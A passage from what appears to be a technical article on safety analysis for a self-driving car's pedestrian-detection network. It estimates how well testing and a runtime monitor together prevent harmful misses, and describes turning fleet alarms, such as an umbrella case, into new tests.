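The three factors of timely coverage can be multiplied because each is a share of the cases left by the previous one. In the next step, the team would make a mistake if it measured the 60 per cent on all of the early network's misses and applied it to the few that remain after testing.

Failures that testing misses are often ones that the monitor's designers never saw either. The same engineers may have listed the dangerous scenes for both the tests and the monitor, using the same recordings and simulator. If nobody thought of a person carrying a large mirror, neither the tests nor the monitor's development included that scene.

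If timely coverage of the surviving misses is only 20 per cent, the system prevents harm in 1 of the 5 misses per 100,000 encounters. The other 4 remain harmful, which is twice the first estimate, or about 200 a year in the fleet.

The original measurement would hardly reveal the problem. Of 100 misses by the early network, the system might handle 59 of the 95 that the team later repairs and 1 of the 5 that remain, for a total of 60 out of 100.

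The team therefore needs to measure timely coverage on misses that its tests failed to find. After the repair, it can ask a separate group to design new scenes without seeing the original list. The team can then run the monitor on any misses the group finds, though there will be few. If the system handles 2 of 10 in time, the 95 per cent confidence interval for timely coverage is about 3 to 56 per cent, so between 2 and 5 harmful misses per 100,000 encounters could remain.

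Dependence between tests and monitoring can also help. If the developers design the monitor for scenes that the tests cover poorly, its timely coverage of the surviving misses may be higher than average. With 80 per cent timely coverage, 1 harmful miss per 100,000 encounters would remain. The team could look for unwanted dependence using common cause analysis, one of VDA's methods, and treat a shared data set or simulator as a possible common cause.

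### Are such numbers too precise?

Much of this arithmetic conflicts with VDA, which states that software, unlike hardware, has no reliable failure probabilities, so an event tree usually cannot estimate risk quantitatively. Quality Digest also prefers the handbook's qualitative ratings to the older occurrence scale, which gave a 10 to failures with a probability of at least 50 per cent and a 1 to those that occur no more than once in 1.5 million opportunities.

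The objection is strongest for the claim that testing and repair remove 95 per cent of harmful misses. To confirm that figure, the team would have to know how often the weaknesses its tests did not find cause a miss. The team can sometimes show that the claim is wrong. For example, the umbrella weakness alone causes 10 misses per 100,000 encounters, so if it is still in the network, the remaining rate cannot be only 5 per 100,000. The claim may still be wrong even if the team finds no such contradiction.

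Other inputs are easier to defend. The team can measure the delay before an alarm and estimate a network's miss rate, with a confidence interval, from independent encounters in a stated operating domain. It should then calculate with ranges. If testing and repair remove 90 to 98 per cent of harmful misses, and timely coverage of the rest is 20 to 60 per cent, then 0.8 to 8 harmful misses per 100,000 encounters remain. This tenfold range can show that the car is safe enough only if the upper end is acceptable, but it is still useful for comparing changes, such as a faster monitor and a more sensitive one.

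A qualitative record can include information that these calculations omit. For the umbrella case, the team can record that the test is new and late, that the monitor depends on radar, that the car cannot stop for people who appear closer than 23 m, and that the same engineers chose the scenes for the test and the monitor. The last point affects neither D nor M, so it needs a written remark. However, a written record alone would not have shown that late alarms cause most of the remaining harm.

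Neither form of record covers scenes that nobody has imagined, so reports from customers' cars are an important source of new rows.

### From an alarm on the road to a new test

VDA recommends using findings from later phases to inform earlier development. For an umbrella miss in a customer's car, this means adding a test before the next release.

Someone first has to find the case. In the fleet of 100,000 cars, the umbrella weakness causes about 10 misses a week, and the monitor detects 9 of them. The cars can save images at a lower alarm threshold than they use for braking, because a false recording only takes up labelling time. But if each car makes one false recording a week, the 9 misses are among about 100,000 recordings. Reviewing these at ten seconds each takes almost 280 hours a week. As in shadow mode, the team can start with recordings in which the driver also braked hard.

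After someone confirms the miss, the team checks whether the design FMEA already lists the cause, and adds a row if it doesn't. The team then stages 200 scenes with other people, umbrellas and streets, and uses half for training and half for the test. Before retraining, it runs the test on the old network. If the old network misses about half of the people, the test can reveal the weakness. If it misses none, the umbrella may not have been the cause, and the team should try other explanations, such as raindrops on the windscreen.

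After retraining, the team runs the new test and repeats the old ones to look for new mistakes. The ratings for the next version can then change for different reasons:

- **D** can improve because the team now has a specific test that has exposed the weakness in an earlier network.
- **O and F** can improve if the retrained network passes, because the weakness is then less likely to remain and to cause misses on the road.
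- **M** needs a new measurement, as after any change to the network.

Until cars with the old network receive the update, the maker could limit their speed in rain at dusk.

Feedback from alarms alone also makes the tests and the monitor more dependent on each other. Suppose 5 misses per 100,000 encounters survive testing, and the monitor detects 1 of them in time to prevent harm but raises no alarm for the other 4. If the team repairs only what the monitor reports, misses fall from 5 to 4, but harmful misses stay at 4. The team therefore also needs cases without an alarm, drawn from crash reports, drivers' complaints and recordings of hard braking.
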